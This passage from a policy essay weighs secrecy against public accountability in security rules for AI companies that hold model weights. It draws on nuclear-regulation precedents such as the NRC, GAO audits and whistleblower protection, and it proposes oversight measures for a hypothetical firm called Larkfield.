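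Congress could give the public more than this under an AI licence by funding an advocate with a security clearance to argue for stricter security in closed hearings. The advocate would need to be independent of the regulator and the companies, and would have access to Larkfield's plan and the protected description of the attacker. Each hearing would mean that a few more people had read page 140, so they should read it in Larkfield's reading room.

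#### The spill at Nuclear Fuel Services

Secrecy can keep people from challenging a regulator's decision because they don't know there is anything to challenge. In 2006, uranium leaked at a Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, and residents didn't learn about it until more than a year later. In February 2007 the NRC settled the matter with an order requiring the company to make improvements, but it kept the order from the public too. People living near the plant therefore couldn't ask for a hearing on whether the improvements were enough until the agency released the order that summer.

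Some documents about a Navy fuel plant deserved protection, but a terrorist would have gained little from learning that a pipe had leaked and the company had promised to improve. In Larkfield's case, the regulator might reasonably wait until the company had closed the connection before announcing a missed repair deadline, since a thief who heard about it would start looking for the connection.

### The case for keeping requirements secret

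Publishing the exact threat that licensees must guard against would help attackers defeat their security. If a published rule required nuclear guards to be able to stop eight attackers, a terrorist group would know to bring nine. Similarly, a foreign intelligence service would know to recruit two employees at an AI company if the rule required the company to resist only one. A sudden requirement to guard against an unusual method could also expose an intelligence source, much as a leaked warning could.

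This argument is strongest when the attacker can barely meet the standard. A major state can often try a stronger method without knowing the exact requirement, although knowing it would save some guesswork. The argument also assumes that the secret requirement is strict enough to be worth protecting. If it is too weak, secrecy hides the weakness from the public as well as from attackers, and GAO's findings suggest that this worry is reasonable.

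A public rule with protected details is probably the best compromise. The public would know which class of attacker a company must stop, and companies would know the details. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes a related comparison between the European Union and the United States. EU officials can demand access to AI models under powers set out in a published law, while the US order relies on criteria that people outside the process can't see.

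### Substitutes for publicity

Someone independent should read the details if the public can't. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did this well in 2006. Its staff read the protected threat assessment, and its public report criticised how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had produced the assessment but didn't reveal the number of attackers or their weapons. An inspector general inside the regulator could do similar work more often, but is easier to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. GAO works for Congress, so the president can't dismiss its auditors over a critical report.

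Congress can also examine secrets itself. It requires the NRC to report every year on its mock attacks, in a classified and an unclassified version. The unclassified version gives the number of exercises the guards failed, but doesn't identify the plants. An AI regulator could similarly publish how many penetration tests reached a company's weights, though with only a dozen licensees, readers might guess which companies had failed.

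Private briefings are less dependable, because a politician who hears something alarming may be unable to tell anyone. From 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would surprise Americans, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining. The public learned only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents, that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Briefings also depend on officials being willing to answer questions. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress were still pressing the White House about its AI framework in October.

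Employees may notice a problem that auditors and politicians miss. The draft AI category lets a Larkfield engineer send page 140 to a senator, but it doesn't stop Larkfield from firing her afterwards. Nuclear workers have better protection. If an employer punishes them for reporting a safety problem, they can complain to the Labor Department, which can order their reinstatement. The draft needs a similar paragraph:

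> (h) No employer may dismiss or punish a person for a disclosure that paragraph (d) allows, or for reporting a suspected violation to the regulator or its inspector general. The Secretary of Labor may order the employer to reinstate and compensate the person.

An engineer could still fear that if she reported a problem, she would never find another job in such a small industry. The inspector general should therefore accept anonymous reports, even though they are harder to investigate.

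Some secrets also become safe to publish. If the regulator raised its requirement from one recruited employee to two, it could release the older document once every licensee had passed a test against the new one. Readers could then judge whether the old requirement had been too weak and whether the regulator had taken too long to replace it. Foreign services would learn something about how the regulator thinks, so the regulator might have to remove a few details from sensitive sources. A fixed review date would help, because officials have little reason to volunteer a document that makes them look careless. Two years might be long enough for most AI threat descriptions. The usual limit for classified documents is ten years, and it can be 25, by which time the models would be mainly of historical interest.
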